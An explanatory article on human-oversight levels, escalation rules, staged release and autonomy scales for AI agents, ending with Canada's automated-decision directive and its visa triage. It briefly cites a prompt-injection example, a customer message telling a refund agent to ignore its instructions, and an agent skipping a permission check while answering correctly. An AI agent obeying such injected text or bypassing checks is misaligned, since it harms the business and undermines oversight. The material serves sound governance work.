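# Grading AI systems by human oversight and releasing them in stages

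## What it means to grade a system by human oversight and release it in stages

Grading a system by human oversight means deciding what part a person plays before or after each kind of decision the system makes takes effect. Releasing it in stages means starting where its mistakes can do little harm and widening its use as evidence of its reliability comes in. Organisations do both with learned systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Nobody can read such a system and list the cases it will get wrong, so people have to find out by watching it work. Hospitals, banks, government departments and driverless-car companies all have this problem. So does any firm that uses an AI agent, which is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts through other software to do things such as send an email or make a payment.

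A system's capability is what it is able to do, and its autonomy level is how much it may do without a person. These can easily differ, since a model that could run a shop's whole refund desk may have permission only to draft replies. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates two aspects of permission, the range of actions open to an agent and its freedom in choosing among them. For example, one coding agent might search any file without asking but have no means of changing one, while another might edit files and browse the web but need a person to approve each step.

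### One refund, four arrangements

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work suited to an agent, because it calls for judgement and has many exceptions. Suppose a customer writes that a £60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The shop's system processes the message, the order history and the refund policy, then outputs a decision to refund the customer.

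In the most cautious arrangement, the system only recommends. A clerk sees the suggestion beside the case, decides what to do and issues the refund himself. Under prior approval (often "human in the loop"), the system prepares the refund and holds it until the clerk approves it. Under monitoring ("human on the loop"), the system issues the refund at once, while a supervisor watches refunds on a screen and can step in. In the last arrangement, the system acts alone, and people review the refund later, if at all, in an audit or after a complaint.

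The biggest change comes between approval and monitoring. If the system recommends or waits for approval, refunds stop when the clerk goes to lunch, but under monitoring they continue. Sometimes the work is too fast for a person to approve each action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, the organisation must either let the system act without approval or leave the action unautomated.

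Published schemes divide the levels of oversight slightly differently, and many number them. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for company agents, sets its lowest level at an agent confined to a test environment. It advises most companies to begin with agents that either only retrieve and summarise information or need approval before they act.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, a system has more autonomy than its policy states. People who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. The paper proposes measuring how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice wrong proposals that a tester has inserted (with the action itself blocked). Lowering a system's autonomy level also doesn't eliminate any particular kind of failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695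 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and every kind occurred at both of the autonomy levels it compares. The level did affect how far the damage reached and whether anyone could undo it.

### Level, escalation and release plan

An autonomy level defines how much the system may do. An organisation also has to decide which cases the system should hand to a person, and how its authority grows or shrinks. A shop might let its system pay refunds without approval, send every claim above £100 to a clerk, and open the service to one customer in a hundred. It can change any of these settings without changing the others.

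The phrase "the autonomy level of the system" is often misleading, because one system can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust for each task and each tool. Dayos, a Singapore automation company in IMDA's case studies, set autonomy this way for its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

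Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, uses the same settings on a larger scale for its AI customer-service agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent hands the conversation to a person when the request falls outside its written routines, when it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or when its confidence is low. The agents make no irrevocable credit decisions. Each new version of the card-delivery agent started with 1% of traffic. That agent's customer-satisfaction score rose 37 percentage points over an earlier version and ended 10 points below the score for expert staff. Gupta and colleagues also warn that a team can usually raise such a score by passing hard cases and angry customers to humans. A system's measured quality therefore depends partly on its rule for handing off cases, and a comparison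 with human staff is fair only if both handle similar cases.

### When a case goes to a person

Escalation means passing a case or an action from the system to a person, either by rule or at the system's request. Most rules are based on the properties below.

| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm would a mistake do? | A £2,000 refund goes to a clerk and a £20 refund does not. |
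| Reversibility | Can anyone undo the action, and how quickly? | The shop can cancel store credit but cannot recall a bank transfer, so transfers need approval. |
| Uncertainty | How likely is the system to be wrong? | The customer's photograph is too blurred to show the crack. |
| Novelty | Is the case unlike those in the system's record? | The claim concerns a product that went on sale yesterday. |
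| Effect on other people | Who else bears the mistake? | The customer accuses a delivery driver of theft. |
| Legal duty | Does a law require a person? | Canada's federal government requires a human in its higher-impact decisions. |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* puts reversibility first because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". It also considers whether someone hostile can shape the system's inputs. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a customer message that orders the agent to ignore its instructions and refund a thousand dollars. OpenAI adds repeated failure as a trigger for human involvement, such as when an agent has tried several times to understand a customer without success. A rule also needs a default for when nobody answers, and IMDA advises refusing the action if the human supervisor can't be reached.

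*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) condenses several of these reasons into one line. The system escalates if

$$p < \tau \quad \text{or the action is irreversible or} \quad \text{cost} > B,$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability of success, $\tau$ the escalation threshold and $B$ a spending limit. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $B$ = £100, the system may issue £60 of store credit at a confidence of 0.95. It must pass on the same credit at 0.8, and a £300 credit at any confidence. If the shop counts payments as irreversible, as IMDA does, then every cash refund goes to a clerk as well.

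The first condition works only if $p$ is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual frequency. Of the claims rated at 95%, about 95% should turn out right. Suppose the shop checks 1,000 claims with that rating and finds that 800 were right. It expected 50 wrong payments but made 200, and no clerk saw them because they all cleared the threshold.

A check can also fail by letting a harmful case through, which is a false negative, or by stopping a harmless one, which is a false positive. Say the shop receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 20 are fraudulent, and its fraud check catches 18 of those but also stops 1% of the honest claims. The clerks then receive about 118 cases, about 100 of them from honest customers. A stricter setting might catch the remaining two frauds but add several hundred more honest customers to the queue. If the clerks can look properly at only 60 cases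 a month, the check already sends them more than they can handle, and sending more will make their review worse. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

An organisation can choose the threshold using evidence instead of intuition. The method in *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) starts with a pilot in which experts grade a sample of the system's answers. It then tests many candidate rules against those grades and, among the rules that pass, picks the one that releases the most answers without review. The organisation sets beforehand the highest acceptable error rate among released answers and the highest acceptable chance that the chosen rule exceeds that rate.

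### The usual order of release

All of this depends on a log that automatically records inputs, outputs, actions, the system version and human interventions in enough detail for someone to reconstruct a decision. Nubank's log covers every call that an agent makes to another program, including any errors, with sensitive fields masked.

The stages themselves follow much the same order in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and reward, and in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for agents. For the refund system they would run like this:

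1. **Offline tests.** The developers run the system on old claims for which they know the right outcome.
2. **Simulation and stress tests.** They feed it invented claims, including dishonest ones, in an environment from which no payment can leave.
3. **Shadow mode.** The system receives live claims and the log records its answers, but nobody acts on them. Clerks decide as before. In medicine the name for this is a silent trial.
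4. **Canary release.** The new version handles a small share of real claims, and the shop compares its results with those of the old arrangement.
5. **Wider release.** The share grows in steps to full use, and monitoring continues.

A gate is the stated condition for moving from one stage to the next. For example, a gate might require the system to have agreed with senior clerks on 98% of claims in shadow mode. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends that gates cover the steps an agent takes as well as its answer, since an agent can skip a permission check and still answer correctly.

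Rollback is the return to an earlier version or to closer human oversight after a problem. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) distinguishes three degrees: removing the new version outright, returning it to shadow mode, and restricting it to lower-risk settings. In the textbook's order, the team must test its rollback before full deployment. Rollback cannot recall money already paid out. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends this point to all irreversible outside effects and calls for separate procedures to compensate for them. It also calls for a canary to have an explicit stop condition and a named authority to stop it. For agents that can alter records, it suggests replacing the live canary with shadow mode or prior approval, which means prior approval can itself be a stage of release.

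An organization can limit exposure by user, tool and system as well as by share of traffic. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, expanded its use of coding agents this way. In October 2025 it gave two agents only to its own staff, for lower-risk systems and without connections to external tool servers. Developers in other agencies come next, followed by outside contractors.

### What a clean record proves

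The evidence at a gate is often a run of cases without a failure. Suppose the canary version has paid 300 refunds, and clerks who checked every one found no mistake. The true failure rate, $p$, may still be above zero. The chance of a clean run of $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$, and the largest failure rate that leaves this chance at 5% or more is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

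The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For $n = 300$ the exact answer is 0.99%, so 300 cases without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about 1%. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. One failure in 300 cases raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

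Under the rule, a small canary release takes a long time to rule out rare failures. If the shop receives 10,000 claims a month and sends 1% of them to the new version, it needs three months to collect 300 cases. Even if all 300 are clean, the failure rate could still be 1%, which would mean 100 wrong refunds a month at full scale. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the shop would need 30,000 clean cases, which would take 25 years. In practice, organisations widen release long before they can exclude rare failures, and they rely on monitoring and rollback to deal with any that occur.

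The arithmetic also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "zero events" report to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, in how many patients and for how long. The cases also need to be independent, because 300 claims about one faulty batch of kettles provide much less evidence than 300 separate tests. The count applies only to one version of the system. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* would treat any version that changes during the canary as a new candidate, unless a separately justified procedure covers the change.

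Above all, the later cases must resemble the tested ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. In one example, the agent has failed ten times at each of four steps. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task stays within 1% for at least 169 attempts at a step. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that success at each step is no likelier in deployment than in the test, and the paper points out that the test does not check this. The assumption may well be false for the refund desk, because fraudsters who learn that no clerk reads the claims will send different ones.

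## Scales of autonomy for AI agents

An organisation that increases a system's authority in steps needs a way to state how much authority the system has at each one. Engineers used numbered scales for this long before language models existed.

### From undersea robots to four separate grades

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects. They favoured adding modest computer help while leaving the higher planning to people, and they described ten ways to divide the work. In the best-known wording, from 2000, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes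 it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. It informs the person only on request at level 8, and only if its program selects that at level 9. At level 10 it acts without involving the person at all. Prior approval is level 5, and monitoring corresponds roughly to levels 6 and 7.

A single number is an awkward way to grade autonomy when a job has several parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the job into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it, and graded each part separately from fully manual to fully automatic.

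Suppose a shop's customer-service office uses two programs. A ranking program reads the 1,000 emails that arrive each day, looks up each customer's orders and sorts the messages by urgency. Clerks then decide how to reply and write the replies. A mailing program sends a message written by a clerk to 10,000 customers the clerk has picked. The ranking program automates almost all of the information gathering and analysis but nothing else, while the mailing program automates only the action. Giving both a middling score would hide where each can go wrong. If the clerks have time for only 300 emails a day, the ranking program in effect determines which 700 customers get no reply, although it has no power to act. The mailing program makes no decisions, but it can send a clerk's typing error to 10,000 people.

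Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose each grade mainly by its effect on the mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and skill loss of the people involved. They treated the automation's reliability and the consequences of mistakes as secondary criteria.

### The user's role as the measure

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) went back to rating autonomy with a single number and proposed five levels, which several later frameworks have adopted. They grade an agent by what its user still does, where the user can be a person or another AI agent. To vary only the user's role, they imagine an agent with the same model and tools at every level and ask it each time to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

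| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand | The plan and every action |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and reads reports while the user analyses data | Can edit the agent's work and take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the research, and asks the user which areas to explore | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
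| 4. Approver | Works alone until it needs a password, a way past an obstacle or a sign-off | Approves consequential actions and can specify in advance which ones count |
| 5. Observer | Produces the finished report alone | Can read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents", a June 2025 paper, placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4.

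They mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. Even a weak agent can have a lot of autonomy if its task is narrow and simple. Like IMDA, they also separate autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use, since an agent that can only call a calculator might process thousands of sums a day with nobody watching.

Developers may have good reasons to choose a low level of autonomy for a capable agent. Someone learning a language gains more from practice than from a finished translation, and in high-stakes expert work a person has to be accountable for the result. Feng and colleagues recommend level 4 for work with many small, low-stakes decisions. They see a case for level 5 mainly where the agent cannot affect the outside world, or where a user's interference would make the result worse.

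An agent's capability doesn't determine its level of autonomy, though it does affect which levels are sensible. Capability matters less when lowering autonomy than when raising it. A developer can make any capable agent wait for approval, but removing the approval step from an unreliable agent lets its mistakes through.

### Certificates, and a test to support them

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, digital documents giving the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular combination of model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, along with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers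 and agents could then look it up.

A new tool or working environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, though minor updates might get a quicker review. Companies that change their agents every few weeks would probably find this burdensome. The certificate also wouldn't fully show how dangerous an agent is. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that can do something harmful after one easy approval is nearly as risky as a level 5 agent that does the same thing alone.

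They suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If the agent passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, a user gives level 4 help, then level 3 help and so on, until the agent passes. The result is the least user involvement the agent needs to pass.

This procedure does not fully separate autonomy from capability. An agent fails the round with no user if it writes bad emails, but also if its designers have blocked it from sending email without approval. The result also depends on where the approval rule is. If the rule is part of the agent, the agent stops and waits, and the test detects the restriction. If the rule exists only in the company's procedures, the agent may pass at level 5 even though in practice clerks approve everything it does.

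### Two scores for one agent

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil that scores capability and permission separately. The capability scale runs from C1, a model that recognises patterns when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. An agent at C3 can complete a task that a person defines, and an agent at C4 can plan and complete open-ended work from a goal.

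The permission scale runs from A1 to A5. At A1 the agent acts only when a person calls it, and at A2 it only gives advice. At A3 it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or some other limit on the damage. At A4 people set the goals and limits but don't approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. At A5 they set only the policy. Reviewers first score the agent's capability, which determines the highest permission level they may consider, and then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the application.

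One of ExxonMobil's agents finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes the request to specialised agents that locate the gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair job. Each specialised agent is at C3, but the reviewers scored the combined system C4 because it can pursue the goal "find and fix". The company runs it at A3, with a person who approves consequential repairs, because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems use. The paper also counts the fact that repairs are reversible in the agent's favour, but this helps only if the person supervising notices a bad repair before other systems have used the data.

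A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is at C3 but may only advise (A2), because a wrong equipment size is hard to correct once the equipment is down a well. The company could raise or lower either system's permission without reassessing its capability.

The rule that a system's capability limits what it is permitted to do works less well for simple automation. A spam filter is a pattern-recognition model, so it belongs at C1, and the paper's table allows C1 systems no more than A1. But spam filters move millions of messages without anyone invoking them. Zheng and colleagues accept elsewhere that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, and that exception seems necessary for spam filters.

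### Levels that change from item to item

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep Feng and colleagues' five levels and add a second scale for what an agent can reach, from text that the user supplies, through read-only access to outside sources, to final changes in official records. They argue that the two scales constrain each other. More autonomy leaves a person fewer chances to correct errors, so the agent's reach should usually shrink. For example, an agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries might reasonably run alone, while one that files contracts should be under a person's direct control.

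Safin and Balta apply this to a public-sector organisation that receives PDFs, emails and receipts. An agent works out which department should handle each item, writes a summary and a justification, and emails the item to that department. In the original design, an expert approved every dispatch. As the classifier became more accurate, the team replaced that checkpoint with an escalation threshold. The agent now sends items above the threshold without review, at level 5, while an expert reviews items below it, at level 4. Safin and Balta do not report the error rate that justified the change or the value of the threshold.

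Safin and Balta treat these emails as reversible because the recipient is a colleague who can redirect a misrouted item. An email promising a customer a refund would be much harder to take back. Their level 5 observer can intervene, whereas the observer in Feng and colleagues' original level 5 has only a log and an off-switch.

### Raising the level on evidence

The public-sector team raised its agent's level because the agent's results had improved. The consensus from an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends this approach for agents in general. Under it, people should make decisions at defined points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Developers should use performance data to judge when they can relax approval requirements, instead of fixing an agent's level once. *A Three-Pillar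 Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) likewise describes four stages, from an agent that only advises to one that works independently within set policies, with each move depending on demonstrated reliability.

Neither version specifies how much evidence is enough. A run of emails that clerks approved counts as evidence only if the clerks read them, so the organisation has to test the clerks with planted errors as well. It also needs to count the small corrections that clerks make before approving, because the errors they fix will reach customers once the approval step is removed.

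### From levels to risk tiers

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels to help decide how strictly an organisation should control an agent. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium and level 5 as high. The assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as reversibility, data sensitivity and how many people a failure could affect. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, whatever its average. Agents in that tier need controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring.

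The autonomy level often has little effect on the result. In one of the paper's illustrations, a decision-support system at level 1 or 2 has a low average score of 1.42 but falls in the high tier because it handles regulated data. Liu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset one serious risk. They acknowledge the objection that it could discourage useful tools.

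### One email agent on two scales

Cheng and colleagues illustrate their framework with a hypothetical email agent for customer service. The agent interprets a customer's request, looks up company information and drafts a reply, which a person approves before it goes out. The table shows how this agent and two versions with more freedom rate under the published definitions of two of the scales.

| Arrangement | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
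|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves every reply before the agent sends it | 4 (approver) | A3 |
| The agent sends routine replies alone and asks before offering a refund | 4 (approver) | A4, or A3 if a correction email counts as limiting the damage |
| The agent sends every reply alone, and a supervisor can read the log and switch it off | 5 (observer) | A4 |

Feng and colleagues' scale gives the same grade to an agent that needs approval for every reply and one that needs approval only for refunds, though the second may send thousands of emails that no clerk has seen. Zheng and colleagues' scale grades the two differently because an email is hard to undo. However, its A3 grade also includes reversible actions that nobody approves, so an agent that sorts incoming mail into folders by itself could have the same grade as one that waits for permission before every reply.

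The scales also make the original agent look more or less autonomous. Feng and colleagues place it one level below the top, while Zheng and colleagues place it in the middle. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reproduces a four-level scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. On that scale, an agent that needs approval before acting has "low-action autonomy", the second-lowest level. Another scale in the survey adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation and counts how many tasks the AI can do alone, which is closer to measuring capability.

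The same level name can mean different things on different scales. On a scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent also reproduce, "consultant" is level 2 and "collaborator" is level 3. Feng and colleagues reverse that order, and their names describe the user's role rather than the AI's. An agent "at consultant level" might therefore give the user advice or ask the user for it.

A small feature of the approval screen can also change the grade. In the activity record that Cheng and colleagues print, the person asks for a different event date instead of simply approving the draft, and the agent rewrites the email. Requesting changes is typical of level 3. If the screen also let the person edit the text directly, the agent would have a feature of level 2.

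### Product, task or action

Feng and colleagues assign levels to whole products, which may be convenient for buyers comparing them. Dayos, the Singapore company that set separate permissions for each type of IT request, shows why assigning a level to each task is more informative. In the public-sector example, even the task is too broad, since two documents can go through the same process at different levels on the same day. Users can also change an agent's level as they work, and measurements of coding agents suggest that users do so as they gain experience. Canada's federal government instead grades each decision by its effect on people.

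An autonomy level is most informative when it applies to one kind of action under stated conditions. For the email agent, a shop might specify that order-status replies go out without approval if the agent's confidence is above 0.95, that refund offers always need a clerk, and that the agent may never close an account. If the shop needs one number for the whole product, the highest level that any action reaches is safer than an average. Certificates would work this way, since they set a maximum, and Liu and colleagues similarly assign a group of agents the tier of its riskiest member. The shop should also report what share of cases goes through at each level, because an agent that sends 5% of its replies alone could have the same maximum as one that sends 95% alone.

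### Whether raters would agree

A scale is useful for approvals or certificates only if different people give the same agent the same grade. Zheng and colleagues make this one of their design principles but leave studying how reviewers' judgements vary to future work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their rubric differently and get different results. Neither paper reports a test in which independent raters graded the same agents, nor do Feng and colleagues or Safin and Balta.

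Two examples suggest that agreement between raters could be poor. Liu and colleagues' rubric gives "full transaction execution authority" a score of 3. But they give their own example of a transaction agent, which they describe as executing purchases and payments, a 1 on that dimension and place it in the medium tier. A second rater who followed the rubric's wording would give it a 3, which would move it to the high tier. The email agent causes a similar problem. A person approves everything it sends, which fits the rubric's lowest score for autonomy, but as a level 4 agent it counts as medium risk.

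A test of agreement would be cheap. Two raters could grade the same 100 agents from written descriptions, without consulting each other. Because they would sometimes agree by luck, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of agents on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each rater puts half the agents at level 3 and half at level 4, and they agree on 60 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 50, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than luck. With raters that inconsistent, a developer whose agent got an unwelcome grade could simply ask for another rater.

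## Canada's rule that higher-impact government decisions need a human

When an automated system contributes to a decision, Canada's federal government grades the decision by its likely effect on people, and the grade determines whether a person must make the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets these rules. It is an internal policy for federal departments rather than an Act of Parliament. The government launched the directive in March 2019, applied it to new systems from April 2020 and last amended it on 24 June 2025.

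The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* estimates that the directive binds about 97 institutions. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems. It covers administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a benefit or a visa. A system that only advises an officer is covered. The directive applies regardless of technique, so hand-written rules can count as well as machine learning. A program that only applies a fixed legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, is not covered because it does not replace anyone's judgement.

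The directive applies once a system affects real clients. A pilot that contributes to decisions about even a few clients counts as production, so a department can't use a canary release to delay compliance. Pure research whose results aren't used in any decision is exempt.

### What each level requires

The directive has four impact levels. The table gives the main requirements in the April 2023 text.

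| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Probably reversible and short-term | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
| Human involvement | None required | None required | A person makes the final decision, and the process has set points for human intervention | As Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
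| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | The same, plus a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | Published general account of common results | Individual explanation with every denial or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top civil servant | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

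A department can also satisfy the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the 2025 amendments as strengthening transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring. The type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the system's impact level.

Oversight requirements change most between Levels II and III. A system at Level I or II may make decisions alone, and the department needs no special approval to run it. From Level III up, a person must make the final decision and the deputy head must approve the system's use.

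### How a questionnaire sets the level

Departments find the level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The current version, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
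| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Risk reduction, such as audit trails and recourse | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The department adds up the risk points to get the raw impact score, $R$, and the mitigation points to get $M$. If $M$ is at least 80% of its maximum, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score:

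$$S = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 = 61.6 \\ 0.85R & \text{if } M \ge 61.6 \end{cases}$$

The level depends on $S$ as a percentage of 169. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% upward.

Suppose a department wants software to decide alone whether injured veterans keep an allowance, and the raw score is 90, which is 53% of the maximum and just inside Level III. With 61 mitigation points, the department gets no deduction, and a person must make every final decision. With 62 points, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the system at Level II. One more mitigation point, perhaps from an additional consultation, removes the requirement for a human decision-maker, although a wrong decision would affect a veteran just as much.

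The deduction can move any raw score from 87 to 99 across this line. Departments must complete the assessment at the start of design and again before production, so a department that scores 61 on mitigation the first time can add safeguards, earn the deduction and drop to Level II before launch. The secretariat states that carrying out the measures a level requires does not lower that level, but a new assessment with updated answers can lower it.

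There is a reasonable case for the deduction because it rewards departments for audit trails and appeal routes that reduce harm. But these safeguards don't serve the same purpose as a human decision-maker. An officer might prevent an allowance from being wrongly stopped, while an audit trail helps someone investigate the mistake months later.

A larger weakness of the raw score is that a system with the maximum score for both type of decision and impact would have only 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. It would need points for its data, algorithm or other features to reach Level III. In the risk classification by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, one maximum rating puts an agent in the highest tier. Departments using the Canadian tool are also told to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so ignorance about a risk lowers the impact score.

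### Which visa findings the system makes

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has used statistical models on visitor visa applications since 2018. It began with online applications from China and India, and extended the models to all applications from outside Canada in January 2022. A visa decision requires findings on both eligibility, which means that the applicant meets the requirements of the visa, and admissibility, which covers matters such as security and criminal history.

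IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, describes the process:

1. The system sorts applications by complexity. Those from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, for example, count as simple.
2. It finds some of the simple applicants eligible without an officer's assessment.
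3. An officer checks those applicants' admissibility and makes the final decision.
4. Officers assess both eligibility and admissibility for everyone else.
5. As a check, the department sends a share of the applications that the system selected for approval to officers for full review.

The system never refuses an application or recommends a refusal. According to the briefing, it makes the eligibility assessment of simple applications 87% faster. The briefing does not give the number of applications approved this way, the share sent back for full review or how often officers then disagreed. Without those figures, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the findings are right.

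An officer makes the final decision on a visitor visa, although the directive doesn't require it. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, lists seven assessments that the department published between August 2021 and September 2023, including the one for visitor visas. All seven systems were at Level II, where the directive lets a system decide alone.

According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, software does make the final approval decision in two other programmes, for some electronic travel authorisations and some applications under an emergency scheme for Ukrainians. Both programmes use rules that officers wrote, with no machine learning, and officers still decide every refusal.

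### Automating approvals but not refusals

An organisation could instead automate every high-confidence finding, favourable or not. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications. A well-calibrated model rates 6,000 as eligible and 1,000 as ineligible, each with 95% confidence, and has lower confidence for the remaining 3,000. If the organisation automates all 7,000 high-confidence findings, about 50 people who qualify will be refused without an officer reviewing their applications.

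Under IRCC's design, officers would assess those 1,000 applications, which means more work for them. The system would still wrongly find about 300 people eligible. The model's unreviewed mistakes would therefore mainly affect the government rather than applicants, though the model would be no more accurate. This is sensible for visitor visas, since a wrongly approved applicant still has to pass the admissibility check, while a wrongly refused one may miss a funeral. It would be a poor design for approving medicines, where a wrong approval is more dangerous than a wrong refusal.

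The design also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 900 from each qualify. The model correctly approves 700 from the first country but only 300 from the second, perhaps because fewer people there have travelled to Canada before. If officers assess everyone else and wrongly refuse 5% of those who qualify, they will refuse 10 qualified people from the first country and 30 from the second. The second country has three times as many wrongful refusals because the model approved fewer of its qualified applicants, even though the model refused nobody. Applicants from the second country will probably wait longer too.

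Auditors would find this only if they counted failing to approve a qualified applicant as an error. Checking a sample of approved applications would not reveal it.

Officers might also treat the lack of an automatic approval as a warning. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) reports that the department trains them not to. For study permit extensions, the department also hides the system's rules and analysis from officers, according to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025). This should reduce automation bias, but it also makes it harder for officers to notice a bad eligibility finding. They can overturn a finding if something in the admissibility check contradicts it, but they don't routinely reassess eligibility, so the officer who makes the final decision may have examined only admissibility.

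The study permit system is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that people can read. Its developers excluded data from before 2024 because Canada had changed its international student programme, and older decisions could have taught the system outdated criteria. The department plans to compare the system's findings with officers' decisions and to check error rates across demographic groups.

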